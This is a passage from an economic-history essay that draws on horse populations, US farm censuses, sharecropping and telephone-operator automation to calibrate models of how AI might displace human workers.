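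Olmstead and Rhode combined several official price series, adjusted them for inflation, and found that a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half what it had been worth in 1915. Tractor prices also fell steeply in the 1910s and early 1920s, and horse prices fell nearly as fast. Yearbook-style summaries on a blog cover later years as well, with prices not adjusted for inflation. *1938* (2013) gives an average of $105.85 for 1910–14, *1939* (2013) gives $70.23 for 1928–37, and *1940* (2013) gives $69.10 for December 1940. These are weak sources, but they suggest that the price was no longer falling much by the 1930s, although about 70 percent of the decline in horse numbers came after 1930.

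Feed became cheaper too. Hay lost about half its value between 1910 and 1930, partly because of tractors. A farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year, and in 1915 horses and mules on and off farms consumed the output of 93 million acres. As their numbers fell, farmers used more of that land to grow food for people, and larger harvests lowered crop prices, including the price of feed. The loss of some horses therefore made the remaining ones cheaper to keep. In a disempowerment model, this coupling would dampen the original loss.

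Falling horse prices slowed the tractor's spread in the South. In 1925 only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had tractors, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920. Northern farms and cities were getting rid of horses, which lowered prices nationally. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped to southern markets the horses they had taken in trade. By 1958 the South Atlantic and East South Central states had 38 percent of the country's horses and mules, up from 17 percent in 1920.

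Many farms kept draft animals alongside tractors for years. In 1940, 53 percent of farms had animals and no tractor, 19 percent had both, and less than 5 percent had only tractors. The share with both reached 25 percent in 1945 and was still 20 percent in 1954. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this mainly to the limits of early tractors, which were useful for plowing but too clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops. *Mechanization*, a short USDA history, dates widespread tractor use to around 1915, when lighter and cheaper models appeared. In 1924 the McCormick-Deering Farmall became the first tractor that could cultivate row crops, and in the 1930s rubber tires made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

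Owners also kept animals they rarely used. Among farms that used horses or mules for field work in 1956, about two-thirds used them on fewer than 10 days that year. The headcount therefore overstates how much work the animals still did, just as a count of weavers would if most of them wove for only a few weeks a year.

### Why breeding fell first

A horse is a capital good that lasts for many years, so an owner may keep using a healthy one even when buying another would make no sense. The first sign of decline should therefore be a fall in births, with the total falling later as older animals die.

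Olmstead and Rhode tested this using the ratio of a mature horse's price to the cost of raising a colt to age three. When a horse sells for less than it costs to raise, buying one is cheaper than breeding one. Economists use a similar ratio, Tobin's q, for company investment. Olmstead and Rhode estimated rearing costs from a 1912 USDA survey and later prices of hay, grain, labor and land. For 1914 to 1960, they related yearly changes in the breeding rate (colts under one year old as a share of all horses and mules) to changes in the ratio in the same year and the previous three years. A lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio went with a fall of roughly 7 to 9 percent in the breeding rate.

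Records of breeding males also show how quickly breeders responded. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which farmers bred with mares to get mules) peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s, most of these states had less than a third as many as ten years earlier. As a result, the average age of the stock rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

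Olmstead and Rhode describe this as a rapid change in expectations about the tractor, but the regression does not show that breeders foresaw anything. They could have been reacting only to current prices, as they did when horse prices fell in the mid-1890s, before tractors mattered. Crop prices also collapsed in the early 1920s, and farmers with less money would have paid less for horses anyway.

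Old age and fewer births can account for the decline in farm horses and mules up to 1940, even if no one got rid of a working animal. USDA reported in 1931 that breeders needed to raise 1 million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts a year to keep the numbers steady, and that they were raising only about half of that. With about 19 million animals on farms, this implies that roughly 7 percent died or wore out each year. Births at half the replacement level would then shrink the total by about 3.4 percent a year. The total shrank by 2.7 percent a year in the 1930s, when breeding recovered a little.

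Reduced breeding and natural deaths can't so easily account for the decline in the 1950s. Even if breeding had stopped completely, a 7 percent death rate would not produce a 10 percent exit rate. An aging stock would have had a higher death rate, and slaughter had also become more common. Csorba reports that federally inspected plants slaughtered 18,700 horses and mules in 1940, or 6 percent of the number "disappearing" from farms, mostly for dog and cat food. By 1956 the figure was 185,000, or 49 percent.

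These percentages need some care because Csorba's number of disappearing animals is the difference between one year's count and the next, so births hide many of the deaths. If about 7 percent of the animals died in 1940, around a million died, and the plants killed only about 2 percent of them. Olmstead and Rhode think many farmers kept their old horses out of affection. The figures also leave out animals killed on farms or in plants without federal inspection.

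New investment also gives an earlier date for the shift to tractors. Olmstead and Rhode calculated how much of the pulling power farmers added each year came from animals and how much from tractors. From the mid-1920s on, animals supplied only 15 to 30 percent of it, except in the worst years of the Depression. In the mid-1920s, about 7 percent of farms had tractors, and animals still provided most of the existing power. Tractors overtook animals in existing power in the 1930s, but the share of farms with tractors did not pass half until the 1950s. A modeler who dated the transition by that share would place it about 25 years too late for breeders.

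The exact percentages depend on how a tractor's horsepower is compared with a horse's, but Olmstead and Rhode report that another common measure would give much the same pattern. Breeding data from the time can be misleading. In USDA's 1925 bulletin, colts were about 6 percent of farm horses in both 1920 and 1924, which suggests that statisticians had carried the 1920 census proportions forward. Olmstead and Rhode used later USDA figures, which show a sharp drop.

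### The cost of upkeep

An owner has a financial reason to keep a work animal only while its output is worth more than the cost of keeping it alive and able to work. Some economists argue that comparative advantage will protect human workers from being displaced as draft horses were. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less other work than it would for someone else, even if that other person is better at everything.

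*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to show why this didn't save the horse. Suppose that in a day a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plow an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. If a farmer has three acres to plow, having the horse plow one of them frees a fifth of the tractor's day, enough to haul 10 more ton-miles.

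The horse is therefore worth 10 ton-miles a day to the farmer. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile (the prices here are invented), the horse brings in $1 a day, which covers an upkeep of 60 cents. If competition from other tractors and trucks lowers the rate to 5 cents, the horse brings in 50 cents and the farmer loses 10 cents a day by keeping it, even though its comparative advantage in plowing is unchanged. Cheaper feed can delay the loss. If feed makes up half of upkeep and its price halves, upkeep falls to 45 cents and the horse is worth keeping until hauling pays less than 4.5 cents a ton-mile.

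A horse is worth breeding only if its earnings will cover the cost of raising it as well as its upkeep. Once it is grown, they only have to cover its upkeep. Suppose a horse earns $20 a year more than its upkeep and works for ten years. Its owner gains by keeping it, but a breeder who spends $250 to raise another like it loses $50. Births can therefore collapse while most working horses are kept.

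Tractors lowered the price of feed as well as the value of a horse's work, so it is not obvious why horses stopped being worth keeping. In a discussion below the essay, its author suggested that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, had not fallen in the same way. Olmstead and Rhode's figures give this some support. Farmers spent 792 million hours caring for horses and mules in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal. Farm wages rose relative to the cost of tractors and fuel, so that time became more expensive compared with using a tractor.

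The author also sketched a version for human workers, in which the economy makes a single good in two ways:

output = A_h × L^α × K_h^(1−α) + A_r × K_r

In the first method, L people work with an amount of equipment K_h. In the second, robots K_r work alone. A_h and A_r stand for the productivity of each method, and α is the weight of labor in the first. Investors move capital to whichever method pays more, until the returns are equal. As robots improve, investors give people less equipment to work with, and the wage, which is the value of an additional worker's output, ends up proportional to

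A_h^(1/α) / A_r^((1−α)/α).

If 1 − α is one-third, its traditional value, wages stay constant only when A_h grows a third as fast as A_r. Suppose robots' productivity grows by 10 percent a year and that of people with equipment by 1.5 percent. Wages then fall by about 2.75 percent a year and halve in about 25 years, so they eventually drop below any fixed cost of living. If A_h instead grows by more than 3.3 percent a year, wages rise. The result depends on the growth rates, and we can't learn from the horse data what they will be for AI. The model also has only one good, so people can't spend their savings on something else that needs human workers.

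### Leontief's comparison and the replies

The economist Wassily Leontief warned that technology could do to workers what it had done to horses. In 1910 horses were essential to farming, transport and war, but by 1960 their number in the United States had fallen by about 85 percent. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982, and his warning seemed to be coming true, but unemployment has mostly stayed well below that level since. Many economists now treat the comparison as a failed prediction.

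Joel Mokyr and colleagues argued from comparative advantage in 2015 that most workers will still have useful tasks even if robots become much more capable. Their argument leaves out the possibility, shown by the upkeep example, that a useful task can pay less than a person needs to live on.

In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) replies that when a machine makes something cheaper, buyers have money left over, which they may spend on things that require human work. Americans spent most of their consumer budget on physical goods in 1929 and now spend about two-thirds of it on services, where more of each dollar goes to workers. He argues that demand for human labor would disappear completely only if no purchase involved human labor at any stage of production. In his illustration, 15 percent of spending still goes to things like elder care, surgery and live performance, and at least 30 percent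 of that pays for human labor, so labor receives at least 4.5 percent of all spending (0.15 × 0.30).

Albrecht calls this a lower bound, but both percentages are assumptions, and he acknowledges that AI could compete in these areas too. Even if the bound holds, it may not help workers much. Labor's share is now near 60 percent, so if it fell to 4.5 percent, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold to keep labor income the same.

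Avoiding zero is also an easy test, since the number of horses never fell to zero. The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, about a fifth of the 1920 total, counting animals on and off farms. Owners kept almost all of them for recreation. This is the kind of work Albrecht expects to last for people, because a machine can't replace a horse for someone who wants to ride one. But recreation supports far fewer horses than farming and transport did.

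Other differences between people and horses matter more. People can own property, and someone with savings, a house or a pension can live on a wage below the cost of upkeep. This protection would have done little for a weaver who owned only a loom. People can also retrain. Horses moved from long-distance coaches to local deliveries, but they could do little besides pull and carry, and engines eventually did both.

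People can vote, strike and petition, and a government may support them after their work has lost its value. Horses had no such protections, although people who profited from them could argue for their continued use. The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for many farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s, but this had little visible effect on the tractor's spread.

For a modeler, the most important difference between horses and people may be how their numbers respond to falling demand. Breeders cut births when horse prices fell, but parents choose how many children to have for many reasons, and lower wages don't reduce the population in the same way. If demand for human labor fell, as many people as before could be competing for less work, so more of the adjustment would come through wages. A single occupation is more like the horse population, because young people can stay out of it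 while existing workers carry on until they retire. An aging trade with few newcomers could be in the position of the horse in 1925, with most of its members still at work.

Despite these differences, the horse is a useful extreme case of a group that has no political voice and faces a machine that can eventually do nearly all of its work. Even so, the number of horses on farms took about forty years to fall by 87 percent.

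## Censuses and surveys: the shrinking farm workforce

In 1850 about half of all Americans lived on farms, and by 2000 fewer than one in fifty did. Federal censuses counted farm residents, agricultural workers and farms, so the record is fuller than the one for British weavers. The displacement of farmers is also closer to the AI scenario than the displacement of horses, because farmers could move to other work.

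Farming's share of the population and the workforce fell decade after decade, but the number of people in farming grew until about 1910 and then changed little for thirty years. *Farms and Farm Structure* (Olmstead and Rhode) puts the farm population at 30.5 to 32.5 million and the number of farms at 6.4 to 6.8 million from 1910 to 1940. Most of the fall in absolute numbers came after 1940.

The table's 1850 farm population comes from *Historical Statistics of the United States* (2006). Two chapters of the 1959 Census of Agriculture, *Farms and Land in Farms* and *Farm Labor, Use of Fertilizer, Farm Expenditures, and Cash Rent*, supply the farm population for 1910 to 1960 and the number of workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Agriculture* gives the number of farms from 1910. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) gives agriculture's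 share of workers in 1970 and 2000, and *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy* gives the farm share of the population in 1970.

| Year | People on farms | Share of population | Workers in agriculture | Share of workers | Farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 11.7 million | 50% | 4.9 million | 64% | 1.4 million |
| 1880 | 22 million | 44% | 8.6 million | 49% | 4.0 million |
| 1910 | 32.1 million | 35% | 11.6 million | 31% | 6.4 million |
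| 1940 | 30.5 million | 23% | 8.8 million | 17% | 6.4 million |
| 1950 | 23.3 million | 15% | 6.9 million | 12% | 5.6 million |
| 1960 | 13.4 million | 7.5% | 4.1 million | 6% | 4.0 million |
| 1970 | – | 5% | – | 4% | 2.9 million |
| 2000 | under 5 million | under 2% | – | 2% | 2.2 million |

The time from peak to half differs by measure. The number of farms peaked at 6.81 million in 1935 and reached half that in 1965, thirty years later. The agricultural workforce peaked around 1910 and halved in the mid-1950s, after about 45 years. The farm population peaked in the mid-1930s and halved around 1960, although that date depends on a change of definition. Workers left farming at a rate of under 1 percent a year from 1910 to 1940, about 2.5 percent in the 1940s and about 5 percent in the 1950s, when the number of farm horses was falling twice as fast.

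Machines saved farm labor long before the workforce began to shrink. The reaper, which cut grain, and the thresher, which separated it from the chaff, reached American farms in the 1830s. Farmers then needed fewer hands at harvest and had less reason to keep a hired man over the winter. But farmland more than tripled between 1850 and 1910, and the number of farm workers more than doubled. Once farmland stopped expanding, savings in labor per acre were more likely to reduce the number of workers.

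The flat national total from 1910 to 1940 also combines regions moving in opposite directions. The number of farms peaked in the Northeast in 1880 and in the Great Lakes states in 1900, while the farm population of the South and West grew until 1935. After the Second World War, the decline reached nearly every state.

The fall began much earlier in Britain. Agriculture employed roughly a fifth of British workers in 1851 and less than a tenth in 1901. The number of farm workers fell too, while American farms were still adding people. British farmers were competing with cheap imported grain, much of it from the United States, and factories and towns offered farm workers other jobs. Tractors played no part in the decline. The American dates therefore can't be used as a general timetable for how fast a country leaves farming.

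### What counts as a farm and a farm worker

Part of the recorded fall in the farm population during the 1950s came from a narrower definition that the Census Bureau adopted in 1960. The recorded number fell by 9.9 million, but an estimated 4.5 million of that, based on small-scale tests, was due to the new definition. Under the old definition, the farm population would have fallen by about 23 percent, not 42 percent, and would not have halved until some years after 1960.

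The definition of a farm has changed more often. *Exploring Alternative Farm Definitions* (O'Donoghue, Hoppe and colleagues, 2009) lists the main versions. In 1850 a farm had to sell at least $100 of produce. In 1870 it needed more than three acres of productive land or $500 of sales, and in 1900 it had to occupy at least one person full time. In 1925 the threshold became three acres or $250 of sales. Since 1975 a farm has been any place that sells, or normally could sell, $1,000 of agricultural goods.

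The Census Bureau's yearly count of farms fell by 274,000, or 10 percent, in 1975, when the series switched to the current definition of a farm. It had fallen by 28,000 the year before, so the new definition probably accounts for most of the 1975 drop.

The $1,000 threshold has not risen with inflation, so it now takes very little to qualify as a farm. In 2006, four acres of corn or five horses were enough. About 440,000 places, more than a fifth of all farms, sold less than $1,000 that year and counted only because they could have sold at least that much. The 2007 Census of Agriculture used new methods intended to count small farms more accurately. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, USDA's statisticians believe these methods explain at least some of the increase in small farms that the census recorded.

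Counts of farm workers differ even more widely. The population census of April 1960 found 4.1 million people in agriculture. A labor force survey found 5.8 million in April 1959, and the Census of Agriculture found 6.3 million in one week late in 1959. Olmstead and Rhode's tractor study implies about 7.1 million for 1960.

Part of the gap comes from people with several jobs. The Census of Agriculture included farm operators who had worked at least one hour in the week and unpaid family members who had worked at least 15, even if they mainly worked elsewhere. The counts also depend on the season. In 1959 the number of farm workers rose from 4.7 million in January to 7.2 million in June. The agricultural censuses counted workers in late September 1939, late March 1940, spring 1950 and November 1959, so some of the change between them is seasonal.

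Age limits and weighting cause smaller differences. Counting workers from age 14 instead of 10 lowers the 1930 total by about 300,000. Estimates of agriculture's share of workers in 1900 range from 37.5 to 41 percent. A modeler can use any of these series as a target for the exit rate, as long as the starting and ending figures come from the same one.

### Farm income and nonfarm income

It is harder to establish how farm families' incomes compared with those of other families. Gardner writes in *Agricultural Income and Finances* that no fully integrated series covers the whole twentieth century. Researchers have had to decide how to value the food families grew for themselves, how to count income from other jobs, and how to adjust for the lower cost of living in rural areas. USDA's estimates of the personal income of farm people, including nonfarm earnings, begin only in 1934. No income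 data comparable to the population figures exist for the second half of the nineteenth century.

Figures for net farm income, which is what operators have left from farming after expenses, go back to 1910. Net farm income rose to $9.1 billion in 1919, fell to $3.4 billion in 1921 when crop prices collapsed after the First World War, and fell again to $2.0 billion in 1932, during the Great Depression. The number of farms did not fall with it, so average net income per farm dropped from about $1,400 in 1919 to about $300 in 1932. Prices in general also fell, which made the loss of purchasing power smaller but still severe.

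Around 1950, farm households had roughly half the income of nonfarm households. By the early 1970s, farm residents' after-tax income was at least 70 percent of other people's, by a USDA measure. Gardner reports that farm and nonfarm incomes were roughly equal after 1990, and Dimitri and colleagues find that the average farm household's income was nearly $8,000 above the national average in 2002. Over the same half century, more than 60 percent of farms disappeared.

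Most of that recovery came from work outside farming. About 30 percent of operators worked off the farm in 1930. By 1970, 54 percent of farm households had off-farm income, and by 2002, 93 percent did. In the 2006 survey that O'Donoghue and colleagues used, the average farm household had an income of $77,654, $8,406 of which (11 percent) came from farming. Households on farms with sales under $1,000 lost about $6,900 on farming but had a total income of about $68,500.

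The broad definition of a farm makes the recovery look better than it was for people who lived by farming. Many households in the later figures have ordinary jobs and own a few acres, while those on farms with sales of at least $500,000 earned about $250,000 on average, most of it from the farm. An average over such different groups is a poor guide to what a small farmer of 1950 would have earned by staying in farming.

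Net farm income gives some idea of how much departures helped the farmers who remained. Between 1948 and 1960, total net farm income fell by 37 percent and the number of farms by 32 percent, so income per farm fell by only about 7 percent before adjusting for inflation. If every farm had stayed and total income had been the same, the average would have fallen by 37 percent. But many of the farms that closed had earned very little, and their closing raised the average without making any surviving farmer richer.

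Farmers differed from handloom weavers mostly in what happened after their incomes first fell. Weavers' pay collapsed while their number was still rising, and farmers also lost income between the wars without leaving in large numbers. But after 1940 many farm families found other jobs, and their incomes caught up as they left farming or combined it with outside work. Weavers found few such jobs, and their pay never recovered as their trade shrank. A disempowerment model that assumes a fixed relationship between income and headcount can't reproduce both histories, so it needs to represent the jobs available elsewhere.

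### Pushed out by machines or drawn away by better pay

Economists call it push when people leave a trade because a machine has taken their work, and pull when they leave because other work pays better. Under push, the trade has more workers than it needs, so pay falls and people leave even for poor jobs. Under pull, workers leave first, pay rises for those who remain, and employers buy machines to replace the people they can't hire. In both cases the records show fewer workers and more machines.

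The timing of the American decline gives some evidence that jobs elsewhere pulled people off farms. Tractors' share of farm pulling power rose from 40 to 65 percent during the 1930s, but the farm population barely changed, going from 30.4 million to 30.5 million. Nonfarm jobs were scarce, and between 1931 and 1933 three-quarters of a million more people moved to farms than away from them. During the 1940s the tractors' share rose by a similar amount, from 65 to 88 percent, but the farm population fell by almost a quarter. The largest part of that fall came between 1940 and 1945, when war industries were hiring and the armed forces were drafting young men.

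This comparison suggests that the supply of other jobs largely determined when people left farms. Machines may still have had an effect. The number of agricultural workers fell by 13 percent in the 1930s while the number of people living on farms held steady, so some people may have lost their farm work and stayed because they had nowhere to go. In that case, some of the people who left during the war had lost their work to machines years earlier.

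Population figures also understate how many people left farms. Farm families had many children, so young people left even when the farm population held constant. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that more than 15 million people moved off farms between 1945 and 1960, while the farm population fell by only about 9 million. Births account for much of the difference.

Machines could also push people out of farming by lowering prices. Demand for food is inelastic, meaning people buy only slightly more when it gets cheaper. If new equipment lowers the price of grain by 10 percent and buyers take 2 percent more, farmers receive about 8 percent less in total. Those who bought the equipment may still gain because their costs have fallen, but those who did not are worse off. Gardner reports that the real prices farmers received have fallen by about half since 1910, and that economists usually attribute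 this mainly to technical progress. A farmer who sold up in 1955 because prices were low and a factory was hiring was both pushed and pulled, even if that farm had never used a machine.

### How much labor tractors saved

Olmstead and Rhode estimated how many hours of farm work the tractor had removed by 1960. They started with a USDA calculation that tractors saved 1.7 billion hours in 1944 compared with 1917–21, including 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of caring for draft animals.

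For the years after 1944, Olmstead and Rhode had to separate the labor saved by the tractor from the labor saved by the machines it pulled or powered, such as combines, corn pickers and cotton pickers. At 1944 rates of labor per acre, farmers would have needed 3.67 billion more hours to grow the major field crops of 1959 than they used. About 1.55 billion of these hours were for work before the harvest and 2.12 billion for the harvest. In their cautious estimate, Olmstead and Rhode attribute three-quarters of the reduction before the harvest to tractors and none of the reduction at harvest, which gives about 1.16 billion hours. Farmers also spent about 580 million fewer hours on animals, after subtracting the extra time they spent repairing tractors. This brings the total reduction attributed to tractors to 1.74 billion hours.

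The savings from the two periods add up to about 3.4 billion hours a year, the work of 1.74 million people. That was about a quarter of farm employment in 1960 and 27.6 percent of the decline since 1910. A more generous estimate credits tractors with all of the preharvest saving and a quarter of the harvest saving, which raises the total to about 4.35 billion hours and the share of the decline to roughly 35 percent. Both shares of the decline use Olmstead and Rhode's figure of about 6.3 million for the fall in farm employment. The census series in the table falls by 7.5 million, which would lower the 27.6 percent to 23 percent.

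By 1944 cars and trucks were also saving 1.5 billion hours a year in hauling and travel, almost as many as tractors saved in the fields and stables.

None of these figures measures how many people lost their work to the tractor. A farmer who bought a tractor because the hired man had left for a factory saved as many hours as one who bought a tractor and then dismissed him. USDA studies found that a main attraction of the tractor was that farmers could do the work on time without depending on hired help, which fits the first case at least as well as the second. The 27.6 percent is best read as measuring how much labor the tractor could replace. A model that treats it as displacement will overstate push if some workers had already left, and the estimate does not show how many had.

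### Sharecroppers and the cotton picker

Cotton farming relied on hand labor longer than wheat farming did. By the late 1930s combines, which cut and thresh grain in one pass, harvested about half of the country's wheat acreage, and by 1950 almost 95 percent. Mechanical harvesting of cotton became routine only by the late 1960s, according to Dimitri and colleagues. Until then, people weeded much of the crop with hoes and picked it by hand.

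Many southern landowners got this labor through sharecropping, in which a family worked a plot and gave the landowner part of the crop as rent. The census counted each plot as a separate farm, even though the landowner usually made many of the farming decisions and croppers seldom stayed on the same land for long. When a landowner ended the arrangement and worked the same fields with a tractor and day laborers, the number of farms fell, even if some of the same people still worked there. Olmstead and Rhode name the decline of sharecropping as an important cause of the fall in the number of farms, and caution that many of the "lost farms" had never been able to support a family.

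The losses fell especially heavily on Black farmers, who made up most of the group labeled nonwhite in the southern census tables. Nationwide, nonwhite tenants ran 718,000 farms in 1920, 521,000 in 1940, 86,000 in 1959 and about 7,000 in 1997. The number of nonwhite farm operators in the South, owners and tenants together, fell from 665,000 in 1945 to 272,000 in 1959. That is a decline of about 6 percent a year, compared with less than 3 percent for all American farms. From 1959 to 1974 the decline was at least 11 percent a year, similar to the rate at which the number of farm horses fell in the 1950s. Some of these farmers stayed in agriculture as wage workers, so the rates measure the loss of farms and not always the loss of farm work.

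Supporters of the push account point out that landowners decided whether to renew a cropper's place, and that machines made croppers unnecessary. Supporters of the pull account reply that workers were already leaving. Black southerners had been moving to northern cities in large numbers since the First World War, for better wages and to escape segregation and violence. Manufacturers began selling a workable mechanical cotton picker only in the 1940s. On this account, landowners mechanized because hand pickers had become scarce and expensive.

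The timing is evidence against the cotton picker as the original cause. More than a quarter of nonwhite tenant farms disappeared between 1920 and 1940, before the machine was in use, and 83 percent of the rest were gone by 1959, about a decade before mechanical harvesting became routine. But the picker was spreading during the 1950s, and it could have displaced many people before its use became routine.

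Tractors could have ended many tenancies while cotton was still picked by hand, and mechanical pickers could have removed the seasonal work later. A sharecropping family was useful to the landowner all year because it plowed, planted and weeded as well as picking. Once a tractor did the plowing, a landowner could hire people by the day for weeding and harvest and had less reason to house a family through the winter. From 1933, federal payments for planting less cotton gave landowners another reason to dismiss tenants, one that involved neither machines nor better pay.

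Wages for hand picking are more informative than dates. If the machine pushed workers out, these wages should have fallen as it arrived in a district, and if the cities drew workers away, wages should have risen first. But wages and machines affect each other. To separate the two effects, researchers can look for places that lost workers for a reason unrelated to machinery and see whether landowners there mechanized sooner. National counts don't allow this comparison, and they are compatible with migration having started the decline and machinery having made it irreversible.

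### Who left

Changes in farmers' ages suggest that the decline depended heavily on young people never taking up farming. The share of farm operators younger than 35 fell from about 29 percent in 1910 to 8 percent in 1997. Olmstead and Rhode write that nonfarm jobs attracted farmers and "especially their children". The share of operators who had been on their present farm for less than five years also fell between 1910 and 1997, from 47 to about 11 percent. Part of that drop reflects the end of sharecropping, because croppers moved often.

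If people farmed for forty years, their ages were evenly spread and nobody new started, about a quarter of the workforce would retire each decade. The agricultural workforce shrank by about 24 percent from 1910 to 1940 and by 22 percent in the 1940s. Retirement and a shortage of entrants could account for all of that, although the war certainly took people in mid-career too. In the 1950s the workforce shrank by 40 percent, so some people must also have left farming before retirement, unless the workforce was much older than this example assumes.

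People counted as leaving the farm workforce did not always stop farming. A man of 45 who took a factory job in 1955 and farmed in the evenings could drop out of the population census's count of agricultural workers while the Census of Agriculture still counted him as running a farm.

Family workers also left faster than hired ones. Between 1950 and 2000, the number of self-employed and family farmworkers fell by 73 percent, from 7.6 to 2.1 million, while hired workers fell by 52 percent, from 2.3 to 1.1 million. If employers had mainly been replacing staff with machines, we would expect the number of hired workers to have fallen faster. The pattern fits better with farms merging and farmers' children taking other jobs, but these totals don't show turnover among hired workers, which may have been high.

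## Linked individual records: what happened to the people displaced

A census total reflects the net effect of people joining and leaving an occupation. If a trade of 1,000 workers shrinks to 700 in ten years, 300 people may have lost their jobs, 300 may have retired without being replaced, or 600 may have left while 300 joined. The totals for American farm workers fit several such histories. Linked records help researchers tell these histories apart by separating incumbents, who already had the job when the machine arrived, from entrants, who would have taken it up later.

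Total employment can be a misleading measure of displacement, as the case of American telephone operators shows. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) count 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. By 1930, 32 percent of the telephones in the Bell system, the country's dominant network, had dials that let callers connect themselves. The total rose in the 1920s even though many cities lost most of their young operators. It fell by only 16 percent in the 1930s, but the number of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the usual recruits, fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of all other operators rose by almost half.

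### How linking works and how it goes wrong

To link two censuses, researchers usually look for entries with the same name, birthplace and year of birth. This works poorly for women, because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a public genealogy site where people build family trees and attach census entries to their ancestors. Someone who knows that her grandmother married in 1922 can attach the entries under both the maiden name and the married name.

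About a third of the operators in the 1920 and 1930 censuses appeared on the site, and about half of those had a link to the next census. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore follow 16,253 women from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, or 17 to 18 percent of the operators they started with.

Missing links distort the results if the missing people differ from those who were linked. Women with many descendants are more likely to appear in a family tree, for example, and women who left town after losing a job may be harder to trace. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to linked women whose characteristics made a link unlikely. Weighting corrects only for characteristics the census recorded, but they also found that a woman's chance of being linked did not depend on whether her city had automated its exchange.

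False links, which join the records of two different people, exaggerate how many people left a trade. Suppose that 80 percent of a trade's members stayed in it for ten years and that one link in ten is false. The wrongly linked people will rarely belong to the trade, so the measured share will be about 72 percent. False links also shrink the measured difference between two groups. If 80 percent stayed in one place and 60 percent in another, the measured shares would be 72 and 54 percent, a gap of 18 points instead of 20.

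### Operators in cities that went automatic

Before dial telephones, an operator connected each local call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 2 percent of American working women did this job. AT&T, the company that ran the Bell system, began recommending mechanical switching for large cities in 1917, mainly because manual switching became too complex as the network grew. Preparing an exchange took two to three years, but the change itself, called a cutover, took a few minutes.

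Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers from company records and thousands of newspaper articles. They concentrated on about 2,850 cities with up to 100,000 people, because these usually converted all their telephones at once. By 1940, 261 of them had done so. Similar towns often converted years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, went automatic in December 1924, and Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, did so in March 1939.

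They matched each operator with working women from her neighborhood who were of similar age and had the same marital status and background. They measured the gap in outcomes between operators and these neighbors, and compared that gap in cities that had a cutover within ten years with the gap in cities that did not. This removes the effect of changes that affected all working women in a city, such as a local slump.

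| Age at first census | Operators' lead over neighbors in holding an operator job ten years later, without a cutover | Reduction in that lead after a cutover | Effect of a cutover on the chance of having any job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 17 points | 5 points | −3 to −4 points, imprecise |
| 21–25 | 25 points | 7 to 8 points | about −3 points, imprecise |
| 26 and over | 40 points | 12 to 14 points | about −7 points |

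Across all ages, a cutover reduced the lead by 8 points, or about a third. The effect was small for the youngest operators because most of them would have left anyway. Operators over 25 were more likely to have made a career of the job, and more than half of those who lost it because of a cutover were out of work ten years later. Very few displaced operators found another job in the telephone industry or ran a switchboard for another employer. Some moved away, especially older operators.

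Among the women still working, those from automated cities were about 10 percentage points more likely than operators from other cities to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations paid about 5 percent less on average. These figures use the typical earnings of women in each occupation in 1940, so they miss any pay cut within an occupation. In a US Women's Bureau survey from the time, 18 of 78 displaced operators in two cities were working for the telephone company again a year later, and 33 had jobs in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before.

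The linked records show that cutovers ended many longer careers, but a model that applies one turnover rate to the whole occupation would predict almost no displacement. According to AT&T memos, up to 40 percent of operators left each year. At that rate, an exchange that stopped hiring would lose 78 percent of its operators in three years, close to the 80 percent cut that AT&T's engineers had projected for large cities. The model's prediction would be wrong because the average combines women who left within months and women who stayed for decades.

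### The young women who came later

After a cutover, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. These jobs made up only about 2 percent of the group's employment, but turnover was so high that 10 to 15 percent of the women in the most affected generations might otherwise have held one at some point.

Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the employment rate of young white, American-born women. The share who worked as telephone operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. The margin of error on the second figure is roughly 0.8 points either way, so the data can't quite rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. The finding is more convincing because other jobs grew at the same time. Among working women in this group, 1.5 percent fewer were operators, 0.5 percent more were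 typists or secretaries, and 0.8 percent more worked in restaurants.

Women aged 16 to 20 mostly moved into restaurant work, which lowered the pay of their average occupation by about 2 percent. For women aged 21 to 25, who more often became typists or secretaries, average pay barely changed. Feigenbaum and Gross detected no general fall in young women's wages, though they could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

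The new secretarial jobs appeared mostly in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence that employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer needed. But employment of young women fell after cutovers in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and new jobs were also less likely to make up the loss in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing.

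The loss of operator jobs mainly kept newcomers out of the occupation, but it harmed incumbents more. In 1932, a young woman who could not become an operator might become a typist at similar pay, while a 35-year-old operator who lost her job was more likely to stop working or take a worse job. A model needs to include both the number of jobs in the occupation and what happens to the people who would have held them.

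### Victorian bootmakers

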